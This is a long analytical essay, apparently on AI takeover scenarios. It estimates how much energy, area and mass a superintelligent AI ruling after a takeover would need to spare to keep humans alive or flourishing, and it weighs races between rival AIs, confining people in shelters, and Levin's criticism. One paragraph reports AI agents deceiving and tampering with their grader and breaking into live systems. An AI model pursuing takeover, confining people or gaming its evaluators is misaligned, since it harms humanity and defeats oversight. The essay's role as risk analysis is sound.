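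The same argument works for energy. Suppose eight billion people go on using as much power as humanity did in 2019, while the total power under the AI's control grows:

| Power the AI controls | Share for everything people use now, 1.8 × 10¹³ W | Share for body heat only, 8 × 10¹¹ W |
|---|---|---|
| The same as people use now | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 times as much | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 times as much, about all the sunlight striking the Earth | 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
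| The Sun's full output | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If a good life takes as much power as people use now, the gap between the two columns is roughly the extra power people need to flourish rather than merely survive. At the start, it is about 96% of everything the AI has. This overstates the difference, because the body heat figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food, and people use a lot of power on things that do them little good. But estimates in money show a similar gap. In another online debate, Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. His opponent replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would take more like 100%.

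The top row also counts people only as an expense, but on the day of the takeover they would still be running the power stations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, Binder (2026) thinks the early boom might draw more human workers into factories. In Thompson's model, people trapped under a superintelligence can make it unprofitable for the AI to take too much by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence. So while the AI needs workers, their work covers part of the cost of looking after them. The expensive period starts when robots can do the work but the economy is still small.

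How long that period lasts depends on how fast the robots multiply. Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how quickly an economy could grow if machines did all the work and built more machines. Using only the production methods of 2017, the economy would double about once a year. At that rate the AI would have 100 times today's power supply in under seven years and 10,000 times in about 13. Binder expects a slower start, however, with electricity generation taking four years to double the first time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the robot population could double within months, partly because a robot can work about five times the hours of a human employee. If the power supply doubled every three months, it would reach 100 times today's level in 20 months.

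### Two AIs in a race

Two AIs in a race can't treat those years of slower growth as only a delay, because whichever grows faster may keep what it takes. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that AIs as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding a couple of days sooner, but a couple of days' lead could give one of them a much larger share of the total.

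Suppose AIs A and B start out the same size, and each doubles every year if it reinvests everything it produces. A spends nothing on people. B pays a fixed amount each year to support them, equal to a fraction *c* of its starting output, and its growth is proportional to what it has left. After *t* years, in units of their starting size:

A = 2ᵗ

B = c + (1 − c) × 2ᵗ

If B only feeds people, which takes 1% of its starting output, it ends up 99% as large as A, or about five days behind. If it keeps them comfortable, which takes half its starting output, it ends up half as large, or a year behind. After ten years the comfortable life takes only about a thousandth of B's output, but B is still half A's size because it never gets back the growth it lost at the start. The gap closes only when there is no room left to grow, and by then A may have claimed most of that room.

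In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists an industrial race as one of the cases in which an AI's tiny motive to keep people alive wouldn't save them. This applies if the AIs can't coordinate and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. Using 1% of its resources to feed people probably isn't substantial, but giving up half of them is. In a race, an AI could therefore leave people in shelters even if it would have given them the whole Earth had it ruled alone.

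Protecting the climate could add to the difference. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy that burned no fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. If it doubled every two years, it would grow 8-fold in six years, while a rival that burned coal and gas and doubled every year would grow 64-fold. People could survive the resulting climate in sealed shelters, but they could live outdoors only if the slower-growing AI won.

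Soares told Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, the rivalry might end before people lost much, though the winner might be the AI that had set aside the fewest resources for them.

Competition could also favour such AIs without any of them planning it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model lineages of AI systems that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. A lineage that helps people uses its own resources to do so, while every lineage can benefit from a larger and more capable human population. Helping can still spread if people repair the helpful systems first after a breakdown, but that advantage disappears once AIs can repair themselves well enough. Lo and Zhao also find that even when competition favours some help for people, it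 may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking. Their model describes many competing lineages, so it applies to the years before one AI holds all the power and to a world that several AIs rule together.

### When air has to be made

An AI with only $1 to spend on your survival can't keep you alive once it has to manufacture your air. A commenter on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point, calling it the difference between caring a little and caring enough. You would need a sealed place to live, such as an O'Neill cylinder, a huge rotating habitat in space. If you stayed in your house instead, the AI would lose whatever it could have made from the ground under it.

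A budget set as a share of the AI's wealth can fail in the same way. An AI might give people a millionth of whatever power it controls at the time, which is a thousand times the share that Greenblatt thinks keeping Earth intact would take. When the AI controls only as much power as humanity uses now, a millionth is 18 megawatts, or 0.002 watts per person, and a human body needs 100 watts. The AI's power would have to double more than 15 times before a millionth of it met everyone's bodily needs, and about 20 times before it covered everything people use today. If its power doubled every year, people would starve because their share would be too small to feed them for about the first 15 years.

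A sensible AI would know that it was going to be rich, so it would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on humans at first and far less later, much as a medical student borrows against a doctor's salary. If it has a rival, though, early spending leaves it less to compete with, and an AI that expects to lose the race has no future wealth to borrow against.

### Shelter first, comfort later

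An AI could avoid most of the cost by keeping people in shelters through the early years and improving their lives afterwards. Suppose B spends 1% of its starting output on people for five years, then raises this to 50%, which makes them comfortable. B ends up about 97% as large as A, rather than half as large. The AI can't delay protecting forests and oceans in the same way unless it has kept enough seeds, animals and genetic records to rebuild them.

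A more extreme version is to store people as scans and rebuild their world later. In the comments on the notes for Redwood Research, one reader thought this would keep the AI's options open, because it could offer stored people to more kinds of buyers and reconstruct the solar system if somebody wanted to pay for it. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive wouldn't take many more resources, and that he expects much of the motive for saving them to be respect for what they want. He also said he had become a bit less optimistic, and now puts the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or harms them about as badly, at perhaps 35%.

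The AIs could also agree to share the cost. If A and B each bore half, neither would fall behind the other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with clashing goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, not catastrophe. This gives some reason to expect AIs to make deals with each other, but people in this situation have no power, and two AIs could keep the peace by dividing the Earth between them. A deal to look after people needs at least one AI that wants it, and each AI must be able to check that the other is doing its share. The AIs might also agree only to what the least interested of them would accept, which could be a shelter.

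The AI could also take people's resources now and return them once it has far more. If its capacity doubled every year, a watt it took and reinvested would become about a thousand watts after ten years, so it could return a hundred watts for each one it took and keep about nine hundred. But nobody could force it to return anything. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that as an AI grew, it would probably lose less by breaking a bargain with humans, and suggested that people might need a device that would destroy some of its resources if it cheated. People under a custodian AI would have no such device unless they had set it up before the takeover, so they would have to rely on the AI wanting to keep its word.

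### Would the people who waited flourish?

People don't flourish in a shelter, but a few bad years needn't ruin a life. A healthy 30-year-old who spent five years in a shelter and the next 50 in a comfortable town, with a family and somewhere to go walking, would probably say their life had gone well. Plenty of people who grew up in wartime went on to live happy lives.

The old and the ill might not survive the wait. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so unless the AI brought better medicine, about 300 million would die during a five-year wait and over a billion during a 20-year one. A woman who was 38 at the start of a ten-year wait might lose her chance to have children, and an eight-year-old would spend the rest of childhood indoors. Other people's later wealth would not give any of them those years back. These losses would barely change the total for an AI that added up human welfare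 over the next million years, so it could choose to wait while caring about humanity a great deal.

Whether early hardship counts as flourishing depends mostly on how long it lasts and how old people are when it starts. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and Binder thinks a decade or so of full automation would be enough. Most people alive at the start would live to see the end of a ten-year wait. A stored person wouldn't experience the wait at all, if the person who wakes up is the same one.

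### Levin's criticism

The arguments on both sides so far assume an AI that weighs what people cost it and acts accordingly. In his 2026 notes on Greenblatt's essay, John Clark Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be so rational. He thinks that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. He imagines a superintelligence running a physics experiment whose results so upset its understanding of the world that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. Telling such an AI that humans need only a billionth of its resources wouldn't help.

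Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This looks more like single-minded pursuit of a score than madness. But it isn't much comfort, since an AI obsessed with its score might not give up even a tiny part of it for anything else.

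Levin also thinks Greenblatt underrates resistance. He expects that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or push it into wiping them out. For the AI to kill billions and spare the rest, it would have to care enough to choose a less deadly takeover, but too little to prevent the deaths its industry caused. He compares the possible outcomes to those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. If AIs take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt estimates around 50%.

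Letting people move freely also takes more resources in the early years because they might resist. Unlike people locked in a shelter, those who can travel can cut power lines or try to build another AI. Carl Shulman has argued that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with that person's food, but he was describing an AI society that already had such machines everywhere. A new custodian AI might have few robots to spare for guarding people, which would give it a reason to keep them locked up even if it had plenty of food and power to give them.

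## What one person needs, from life support to a full life

Whether an AI has plenty of food and power to give people depends on how much each person uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of 100 watts per body comes to 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people, or 820 for the roughly 8.2 billion alive now. A hundred watts equals about 2,070 kilocalories a day, which is about right for what people eat, but food is only part of what a person needs to stay alive.

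### Air, water and food

Space agencies have worked out the rest in detail, because a spacecraft has to supply everything an astronaut needs. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) gives daily amounts for an 82-kilogram crew member who exercises. The astronaut breathes in 0.82 kilograms of oxygen, breathes out 1.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide, takes in 2.5 kilograms of water, and eats 1.5 kilograms of food containing 12.6 megajoules. This food supplies 146 watts, nearly 50% more than Yudkowsky's figure, partly because astronauts are bigger than the average of his eight billion people, who include babies. The air also has to stay at a bearable temperature. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets the limits at 18 °C in humid air and 27 °C in dry air.

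To stay alive, a person needs less than five kilograms of oxygen, food and water a day. The 1990 space station plans reproduced in the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* list 31 kilograms of supplies per person per day, about four fifths of which is water for washing bodies, clothes and dishes. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could skip most of the washing, but it would save little water because the water can be recycled. Even if the AI kept a tonne in the pipes for each person alive today, it would need only about six billionths of the water in the oceans.

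Food takes much more energy than the other supplies, because plants turn only a few percent of the light they receive into anything people can eat. At a NASA summer study in 1977, Bock, Lambrou and Simon worked out how much lighting a sealed space settlement would need if it grew its own food under lamps. They allowed 44 square metres of crops per person and 250 watts of lamps per square metre, switched on half the time:

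44 m² × 250 W/m² × 0.5 = 5,500 W

Lights for the animals, the drying rooms and the food processing bring the farm's power use to about 5,700 watts, ten times the 557 watts allowed for lighting everyone's homes, schools, shops and parks. If the settlers ate as much as NASA's astronauts, the farm would use about 39 watts of electricity for every watt of food energy.

Good LED lamps now give about three times as much light per watt as Bock and his colleagues assumed, so a modern farm could probably use much less power, though it could also use much more. *Space Farm Electrical Requirements*, a study of farms for a settlement of a hundred people, puts the worst case at anywhere from 1 kilowatt per person in a very early settlement to 117 kilowatts in a well-developed one, and finds that a farm's electrical requirements depend mostly on moving fluids. A superintelligence might make food in a factory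 instead of growing plants. If the factory turned a tenth of its electricity into food energy, each person's 100 watts of food would take a kilowatt.

People who keep their open fields need no lamps to grow food, because the Sun provides the light. Their crops still use sunlight that an AI might want for something else.

### The energy for a decent life

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated how little energy everyone on Earth could live on comfortably in 2050. They listed what a decent life requires, decided how much of each thing is enough, and multiplied each amount by the energy needed per unit with the best available technology. For hot water, they allowed each person 20 litres a day at 96 to 220 kilojoules per litre, depending on the climate, which comes to 0.7 to 1.6 gigajoules a year.

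The life they describe is modest. Four people share a home of 60 square metres that is warm in winter and cool in summer, with a fridge-freezer, a cooker and a laptop. Everyone over ten has a phone. Each year, each person gets four kilograms of new clothes and travels between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres, mostly by public transport. There are also schools and hospitals.

All of this takes 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, or 485 watts. (One gigajoule a year is about 32 watts.) The figure is as low as 13 gigajoules in some countries and as high as 18.4 in cold ones where people have to travel a long way. Food and travel take about 3 gigajoules each. Housing, hygiene and healthcare take about 1.5 each, while clothes, schools and communications together take nearly 2. The remaining 3 go to the power supply, shops and freight.

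Of these items, subsistence requires only food, housing, hygiene and healthcare, which together take about 7.5 gigajoules a year. Adding a proportional share of the power supply and freight brings the total to roughly 9 gigajoules, or 290 watts. On these assumptions, a decent life takes about 1.7 times as much energy as subsistence. The true ratio is probably a little higher, because the healthcare figure includes full hospitals as well as basic medicine.

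The low total depends on excellent technology and on people not wanting much. When Millward-Hopkins and his colleagues allowed smaller households, bigger homes, more meat and more flying, the total rose to 24 gigajoules. It rose to 26 with less advanced technology alone, and to 40 with both changes. They also warn that adding up needs one by one tends to underestimate the total, because it is easier to forget an item than to count it twice.

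A later study, *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* (2021), gives a similar total of about 156 exajoules a year for everyone in 2050, according to Sun-Connect's *Is fighting poverty compatible with fighting climate change*. With 9.7 billion people, that would be about 16 gigajoules each. Travel takes almost half of it, the World Economic Forum (2021) reported, whereas Millward-Hopkins and his colleagues gave it only a fifth. Freedom to move could therefore take more energy than any other part of a good life. *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* also found that the energy needed for the same standard of living varies up to fourfold between countries, which it attributes to climate, diet, transport and how many people live in cities. An AI could save energy by moving everybody to compact towns with mild weather, but many people would hate to leave home.

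*Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (2025) put the energy needed to meet everyone's needs at around a third of what the world now uses. Many people still go without because others use so much more. Researchers at IIASA, an Austrian research institute, have since built a model called DESIRE to count people who lack the energy for basic household needs. Pressenza reports that this number falls by over 90% in the researchers' scenarios that prioritize sustainable development.

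An AI could hand out energy equally. If it instead let people trade and grow rich, it might have to supply twice as much to secure a decent living for everyone (Millward-Hopkins, *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, 2022). Even twice 15.3 gigajoules is well under half of today's average.

### Where more energy stops helping

The average person now uses about 80 gigajoules a year, or 2,500 watts. This is primary energy, which includes what power stations and refineries lose, so the gap with 15.3 gigajoules is partly a difference in counting. Late Stone Age foragers used about 5 gigajoules, including firewood. In the countries that use the most, people average over 200 gigajoules, or more than 6,300 watts, even without the conversion losses.

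The first increases in energy use seem to bring most of the benefit. A study in *Ecosphere* compared about 140 countries and found that life expectancy, infant mortality, food supply and sanitation all improved as people used more energy, then levelled off. Energy Connects' *World Doesn't Need More Energy to End Poverty, Study Says* reports that most of these measures level off below the world average of 79 gigajoules per person. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite other research that finds the gains end at 100 to 150 gigajoules. The estimates may differ partly because some researchers count the energy that went into imported goods and others don't.

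The studies suggest that an AI could bring most people the main health benefits of energy by giving everyone today's average amount. Neither result sets a limit on how good life can be, and a person with 500 gigajoules a year might take up flying and love it. Countries that use a lot of energy also waste a lot of it, and life expectancy doesn't measure how much people enjoy their lives.

| Use of energy | Watts per person | Watts for 8.2 billion people | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
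|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food a body burns | 100 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Subsistence, with crops grown outdoors | 290 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Decent living, with crops grown outdoors | 485 | 4 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Today's world average | 2,500 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Lamps for an indoor farm, 1977 design | 5,700 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
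| The countries that use the most | 6,300 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

Growing everyone's food under the 1977 lamps would take more than twice the energy humanity used in 2019. So feeding people indoors could take more energy than giving them a comfortable life outdoors.

### Room

Crews in sealed buildings have lived in very little space. Lunar Palace 1, a closed test habitat in Beijing, has a living cabin 14 metres long and 3 metres wide for four people, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. That is 10.5 square metres per person, including the shared bathroom and a room for rearing insects. With the plant cabins, the building covers 160 square metres, or 40 per person.

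In 1975, participants in a summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center estimated how much room people would need to spend their lives and raise families in space. They designed a habitat for 10,000 people in a torus, a ring-shaped tube that spins to imitate gravity. *Human Needs in Space*, the National Space Society's online copy of a chapter from the study, gives 155 square metres of floor per person. Much of this floor is stacked in storeys, so each person takes up only 67 square metres of ground.

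The planners mostly took these numbers from ordinary towns. The National Space Society's *Space Requirements of Various Community Activities* explains that they used building codes to set the size of a house for a family of four at 148 square metres, then added some outdoor space. American cities averaged 18 square metres of park per person, but the planners allowed only 10 because people could also use the farms as open space. They gave transport a quarter of the land it takes in American cities because most people would walk. Farming takes 61 of the 155 square metres of floor.

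At 67 square metres of ground each, people would be crowded, but some city residents already had less. People in Manhattan had 38 square metres each at the time, and people in Rome had 40, though they could leave by train. At 67 square metres each, 8.2 billion people would fit into an area the size of France. Earth has about 1.8 hectares (18,000 square metres) of land per person, about 270 times as much, but a lot of it is desert or ice.

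The planners could have saved material by making the settlement less pleasant. They considered splitting it into 25 pairs of small spheres joined by cables, which would have halved the weight of the structure, but rejected this largely because the short views and crowded cables would feel oppressive. People could see up to 640 metres in the torus, compared with 130 in the spheres, according to another chapter on the National Space Society website. The structure was a tiny part of the settlement's total mass, so the better view increased that total by less than 1%. A stack of narrow rings would have saved nearly 30%, but would have limited the view to 161 metres.

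### The mass of a shielded habitat

Almost all of the torus's mass is shielding against cosmic rays, fast particles that damage the body. On Earth, about 10 tonnes of air above every square metre provides this protection. The 1975 planners needed 4.5 tonnes of rock or slag per square metre to keep radiation low enough for the general public. For 10,000 people, the torus needs 9.9 million tonnes of shielding, 150,000 tonnes of structure and 44,000 tonnes of air, or about 1,010 tonnes per person. Bock and colleagues allow up to 53 tonnes more for each person's housing, furniture and belongings.

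Larger habitats need less shielding per person because they have less surface area relative to their volume. A sphere for 75,000 people would need about 620 tonnes per person. For a cylinder housing 820,000, the study's table gives a total shield of 23.3 million tonnes, but covering the cylinder's 60 million square metres at 4.5 tonnes per square metre would take about 270 million tonnes, or 330 per person. *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020) finds that as a settlement's spheres grow, the mass per person falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the population. A settlement with a thousand times as many people would need about a tenth as much shielding per person.

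An AI could also save material by giving people thinner shielding against cosmic rays. Bock and his colleagues calculated that a shield half as thick would hold the dose to the limit for radiation workers, which was ten times the limit for the public. An AI that counts only whether people are alive this year would readily accept the higher dose.

*Terraforming the dwarf planet* (2020) proposes a far more generous design, for settlements orbiting Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. Each person would get 2,000 square metres, full Earth gravity, natural sunlight and soil deep enough for trees. The estimated mass is 10,000 tonnes per person, mostly soil and shielding.

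A bare shelter would be much lighter. If the AI housed 10,000 people in a single sphere, with 125 cubic metres each as in Lunar Palace 1 (including its farm), the sphere would be about 134 metres across. It would need 250,000 tonnes of shielding, or 25 tonnes per person. Without spin, though, its occupants would be weightless. Early astronauts lost 1 to 2 percent of the calcium in their bones each month, so the shelter might not keep people alive for long unless the AI had a medical solution. Burying it on a planet would provide both shielding and some gravity.

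The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, which gives these shares:

| Housing for 8.2 billion people | Mass per person | Total mass | Share of the asteroid belt | Share of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded shelter | 25 tonnes | 2 × 10¹⁴ kg | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1975 torus, with its contents | 1,060 tonnes | 9 × 10¹⁵ kg | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ceres habitat with trees | 10,000 tonnes | 8 × 10¹⁶ kg | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

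Even the habitats with trees would use only about a thirty-thousandth of the asteroid belt, though not all of the belt is useful. People need nitrogen in their air and soil, and the designers chose Ceres partly because it is more likely than other asteroids to have enough.

Building the habitats would be harder than finding the rock. The Ceres design takes 10¹³ joules of manufacturing energy per person, largely for steel that can withstand the spin. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 145 years of humanity's energy use at the 2019 rate. All the sunlight that strikes the Earth would supply it in five and a half days, and the Sun's full output would supply it in a fifth of a millisecond. Once it had a Dyson swarm, an AI could therefore build everyone a home with a wood outside using very little of its energy, but it couldn't do so when it had only just taken over.

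### Sealed worlds that people have tried

A habitat that imports nothing has to recycle exhaled breath into breathable air and sewage into food. Engineers have done this on a small scale for decades. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization* describes NASA tests between 1995 and 1997 in which a wheat crop renewed the air for one person for 15 days. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* reports an experiment in which one person lived for 48 hours in a sealed chamber full of plants. The air started at 12.4% oxygen, and the plants raised it most of the way to the 21% found outdoors.

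Soviet researchers built the first long-running systems in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, beginning with BIOS-1, in which algae made the oxygen for one person. Its successor, BIOS-3, housed three people with both algae and larger plants, according to *Use of Photobioreactors in Regenerative Life Support Systems for Human Space Exploration*. The longest BIOS-3 run lasted about six months, in 1972 and 1973, and the crew still ate some food from outside. NASA later planned a large closed habitat but dropped the programme. China's space agency drew on NASA's published plans, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, and has since supplied a crew of four with air, water and food for a year.

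Biosphere 2, a much more ambitious American project, housed eight people under glass in Arizona for two years with a farm, rainforest, savanna, desert, marshes and small ocean. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives the facility's size as 12,700 square metres and its average power supply as 700 kilowatts.

| Experiment | Crew | Area | Longest stay or run | What it recycled | What fell short |
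|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | 3 | About 126 m² | About 6 months | Air, most water and some food | Some food came from outside |
| Biosphere 2 | 8 | 12,700 m² | 2 years | Almost all material, until the crew needed extra oxygen | Oxygen fell from 21% to 14% |
| Lunar Palace 1, first long run | 3 | 69 m² of crops | 105 days | Air, water and nutrients | The crops couldn't absorb enough carbon dioxide for three men |
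| Lunar Palace 1, year-long run | 4 at a time | 160 m² | 370 days in all, with two changes of crew | Air, water and food | No crew stayed for more than 200 days in a row |

In Biosphere 2, microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the concrete walls absorbed it first, forming calcium carbonate. After 16 months the air had about as much oxygen as mountain air at more than 3,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out.

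Lunar Palace 1 did better with a simpler design that grew crops in trays and left out the rainforest. The balance was still delicate. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in the 105-day run, the plants couldn't absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men but could handle the smaller amount from one man and two women. By the year-long run, the habitat grew more than 35 kinds of crops. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes it as completely airtight, with no exchange of material with the outside.

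People don't always live as planners expect, even in a tightly controlled habitat. In a separate Chinese trial, four people spent 180 days in a sealed set of cabins and greenhouses, where they grew 25 kinds of plants. The planners included a daily multivitamin to fill gaps in the diet, but the crew later admitted they hadn't taken it, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*.

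### How small can a living world be?

A sealed ecosystem can be tiny if it doesn't have to support people. *Euglena, a Gravitactic Flagellate of Multiple Usages* describes a sealed 11-litre tank of the single-celled organism *Euglena* that researchers kept going for more than 600 days without adding anything. *Synthetic Ecosystems* traces research on sealed miniature ecosystems back to the 1960s and notes that scientists have often learned the most about what makes one stable from the failures.

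How much air people need around them depends on how closely somebody is monitoring it. Lunar Palace 1 holds 500 cubic metres of air, and four people breathe out about 4.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. If its plants suddenly stopped absorbing carbon dioxide, the gas would reach 1% of the air in a little over two days. NASA requires space station crews to bring carbon dioxide down when it reaches that level. In the 1975 torus, which has nearly 7,000 cubic metres of air per person, reaching it would take about four months. On Earth, it would take more than 20,000 years from human breath alone.

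With good machines and constant attention, 40 square metres per person is enough to keep people alive. Nobody has shown how much space a sealed habitat with people in it would need to maintain itself. Biosphere 2 had almost 1,600 square metres per person and still needed outside help. A superintelligence could probably monitor a small habitat far more carefully than any human crew, and would avoid Biosphere 2's mistake of combining rich soil with bare concrete. But the people inside would depend on it every day. They might die if it stopped tending the habitat for a week, whereas people on a living Earth might not notice its absence.

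Complicated living systems can also take a lot of power when people build them from scratch. Biosphere 2 used 87.5 kilowatts of outside power per person, on top of sunlight. If 8.2 billion people lived like that, they would need 40 times as much energy as humanity used in 2019. A better design would surely use less, but the comparison shows how much life support the Earth provides without electricity. That is one reason to consider what a ruling AI would give up by sparing the planet.

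### What people lose without wild nature

A habitat can offer some contact with nature. The 1975 planners wanted plants, pets, livestock and children running about in the settlement, so that it wouldn't feel completely regimented. They doubted that fake nature would help, because people usually recognise it as fake and then find the place even more artificial. They made an exception for miniature landscapes like Japanese gardens, which aren't meant to pass for anything else.

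Wild nature needs far more room. Biosphere 2's rainforest covered 1,900 square metres, about a quarter of a football pitch, while a single jaguar may roam over tens of square kilometres. Even at 2,000 square metres per person, a Ceres habitat with 10,000 people would cover only 20 square kilometres. If many such habitats were joined, as the Ceres design allows, there could be enough land to set some aside for a real forest. Somebody would still have to choose the species and keep them alive. The design is also meant to provide ideal weather with no natural disasters, which some people would enjoy but which might make a sailor or a mountaineer miserable.

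Some of the loss would remain even if the AI built a perfect forest. A woman who has fished the same river since childhood doesn't want a different river with equally good fish. Many people who will never visit the Amazon are glad it exists, and no amount of floor space would make up for losing it. How much these losses count depends partly on taste, and someone who has always lived in central Tokyo might hardly feel them.

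### Company, free time and other cheap goods

Some of the best things in life, such as friendship, singing, prayer, falling in love and arguing about football, take almost no resources beyond those that keep people alive. Two friends talking in the same room use about as much food, air and warmth as two people sitting alone in separate rooms. An AI that already houses people can give them company by unlocking the doors between them. It can also give them free time without using more resources, because its machines do the work.

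Other goods take a little energy. An hour's walk each day burns perhaps 240 extra kilocalories, or about 12 watts averaged over the day. If everyone took one, the extra food energy would be roughly half a percent of the energy humanity used in 2019. Millward-Hopkins and his colleagues estimate that the networks and data centres that let people talk to distant relatives use about 0.4 gigajoules per person a year, or 13 watts. Parents need no extra power to love their children, but children need their own food and room, so the energy required for them depends on how the population grows.

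Giving people choices can also take few resources. The 1975 planners wanted settlers to finish and rearrange the buildings themselves, because they thought a settlement that was complete on arrival would have "motel banality". Letting a family paint its own kitchen or swap homes with the neighbours hardly changes the mass of the settlement, yet people might refuse to give up such choices for another hundred square metres.

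*A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* allows 2 kilowatts per person to run the colony and another 3.6 for the settlers' way of life, excluding heating. Of that 3.6, it assigns 1.1 to industry, 0.9 to homes, and 0.7 to shops and offices. Transport takes only 0.1 because there is nowhere far to go in a colony of about a thousand people, which also makes freedom to move worth less there.

### From subsistence to flourishing

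Combining these figures gives the resources each level requires and their ratio to subsistence. The rows are examples, because an AI could choose power and space separately. It could easily give people a large garden and little electricity.

| Level | Power per person | Area per person | Mass per person in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence in a shelter | 290 W | 40 m² | 25 tonnes |
| A modest good life in a crowded town | 485 W (1.7 times) | 155 m² of floor (4 times) | 1,060 tonnes (about 40 times) |
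| Today's average energy use, in a habitat with trees | 2,500 W (9 times) | 2,000 m² (50 times) | 10,000 tonnes (400 times) |
| Rich-country energy use, on an intact Earth | 6,300 W (22 times) | 18,000 m² of land (450 times) | Does not apply |

Flourishing adds much more to the mass and space people need than to their energy use. Even the 400-fold increase in mass is trivial for an AI with access to the asteroid belt, but the 50-fold increase in area could matter a great deal for one with little land to spare. Moving all 8.2 billion people from the first row to the third would take about as much extra power as humanity used in 2019.

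The power column assumes that crops grow in sunlight. If they grew under the 1977 lamps instead, every row would need another 5,700 watts. A modest good life would then take only 3% more power than subsistence, and living like people in the richest countries would take only twice as much as subsistence. The more power it takes to keep people alive, the smaller the percentage increase needed to let them live well.

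## Keeping Earth habitable beside solar-system industry

An AI that leaves the Earth intact doesn't have to build or run a living world for people, but it gives up some sunlight, a place to put its factories, and 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock and metal. Some of these losses are tiny however the AI builds its industry, while others could be millions of times larger in one design than in another.

### Sunlight

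The Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the Sun at its centre and the Earth on its surface:

π × (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ (4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky's estimate for a gap is right for the light that reaches the Earth, but a gap close to the Sun would have to let out far more. Ordinary daylight comes from the Sun's whole disc, which is 1.39 million kilometres across, so the gap would have to be much wider than the Earth for the Earth to keep its normal daylight.

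Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, suggest putting the collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, which is 39% of the Earth's. The gap there has to be nearly as wide as the Sun itself:

0.61 × 1,391,000 km + 0.39 × 12,756 km ≈ 850,000 km

As a share of the sphere at that distance, this is

(850,000 km)² ÷ (16 × (57.9 million km)²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

The same share of the Sun's light escapes through the gap, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. That share of Bernard Arnault's fortune would be $2.3 million instead of $77. If the AI treated the Sun as a point, it would leave a gap only 5,000 kilometres wide, and the Earth would get about a thirty-thousandth of its normal daylight.

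The AI could recover nearly all of the difference. At Earth's distance, the escaping light has spread over a patch 4.4 million kilometres wide, so most of it misses the planet. Collectors farther out could catch this light, which would bring the loss back down to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The gap also has to follow the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance goes round the Sun in 88 days, so if it orbits in the same plane as the Earth it will pass between the Earth and the Sun every 116 days. It would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours each time. The AI could choose instead to keep a permanent band clear all the way round, which is simpler but wastes more light:

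850,000 km ÷ (2 × 57.9 million km) ≈ 0.7%

Treating the Sun as a point gives only 4 × 10⁻⁵ for this band, about 170 times too little.

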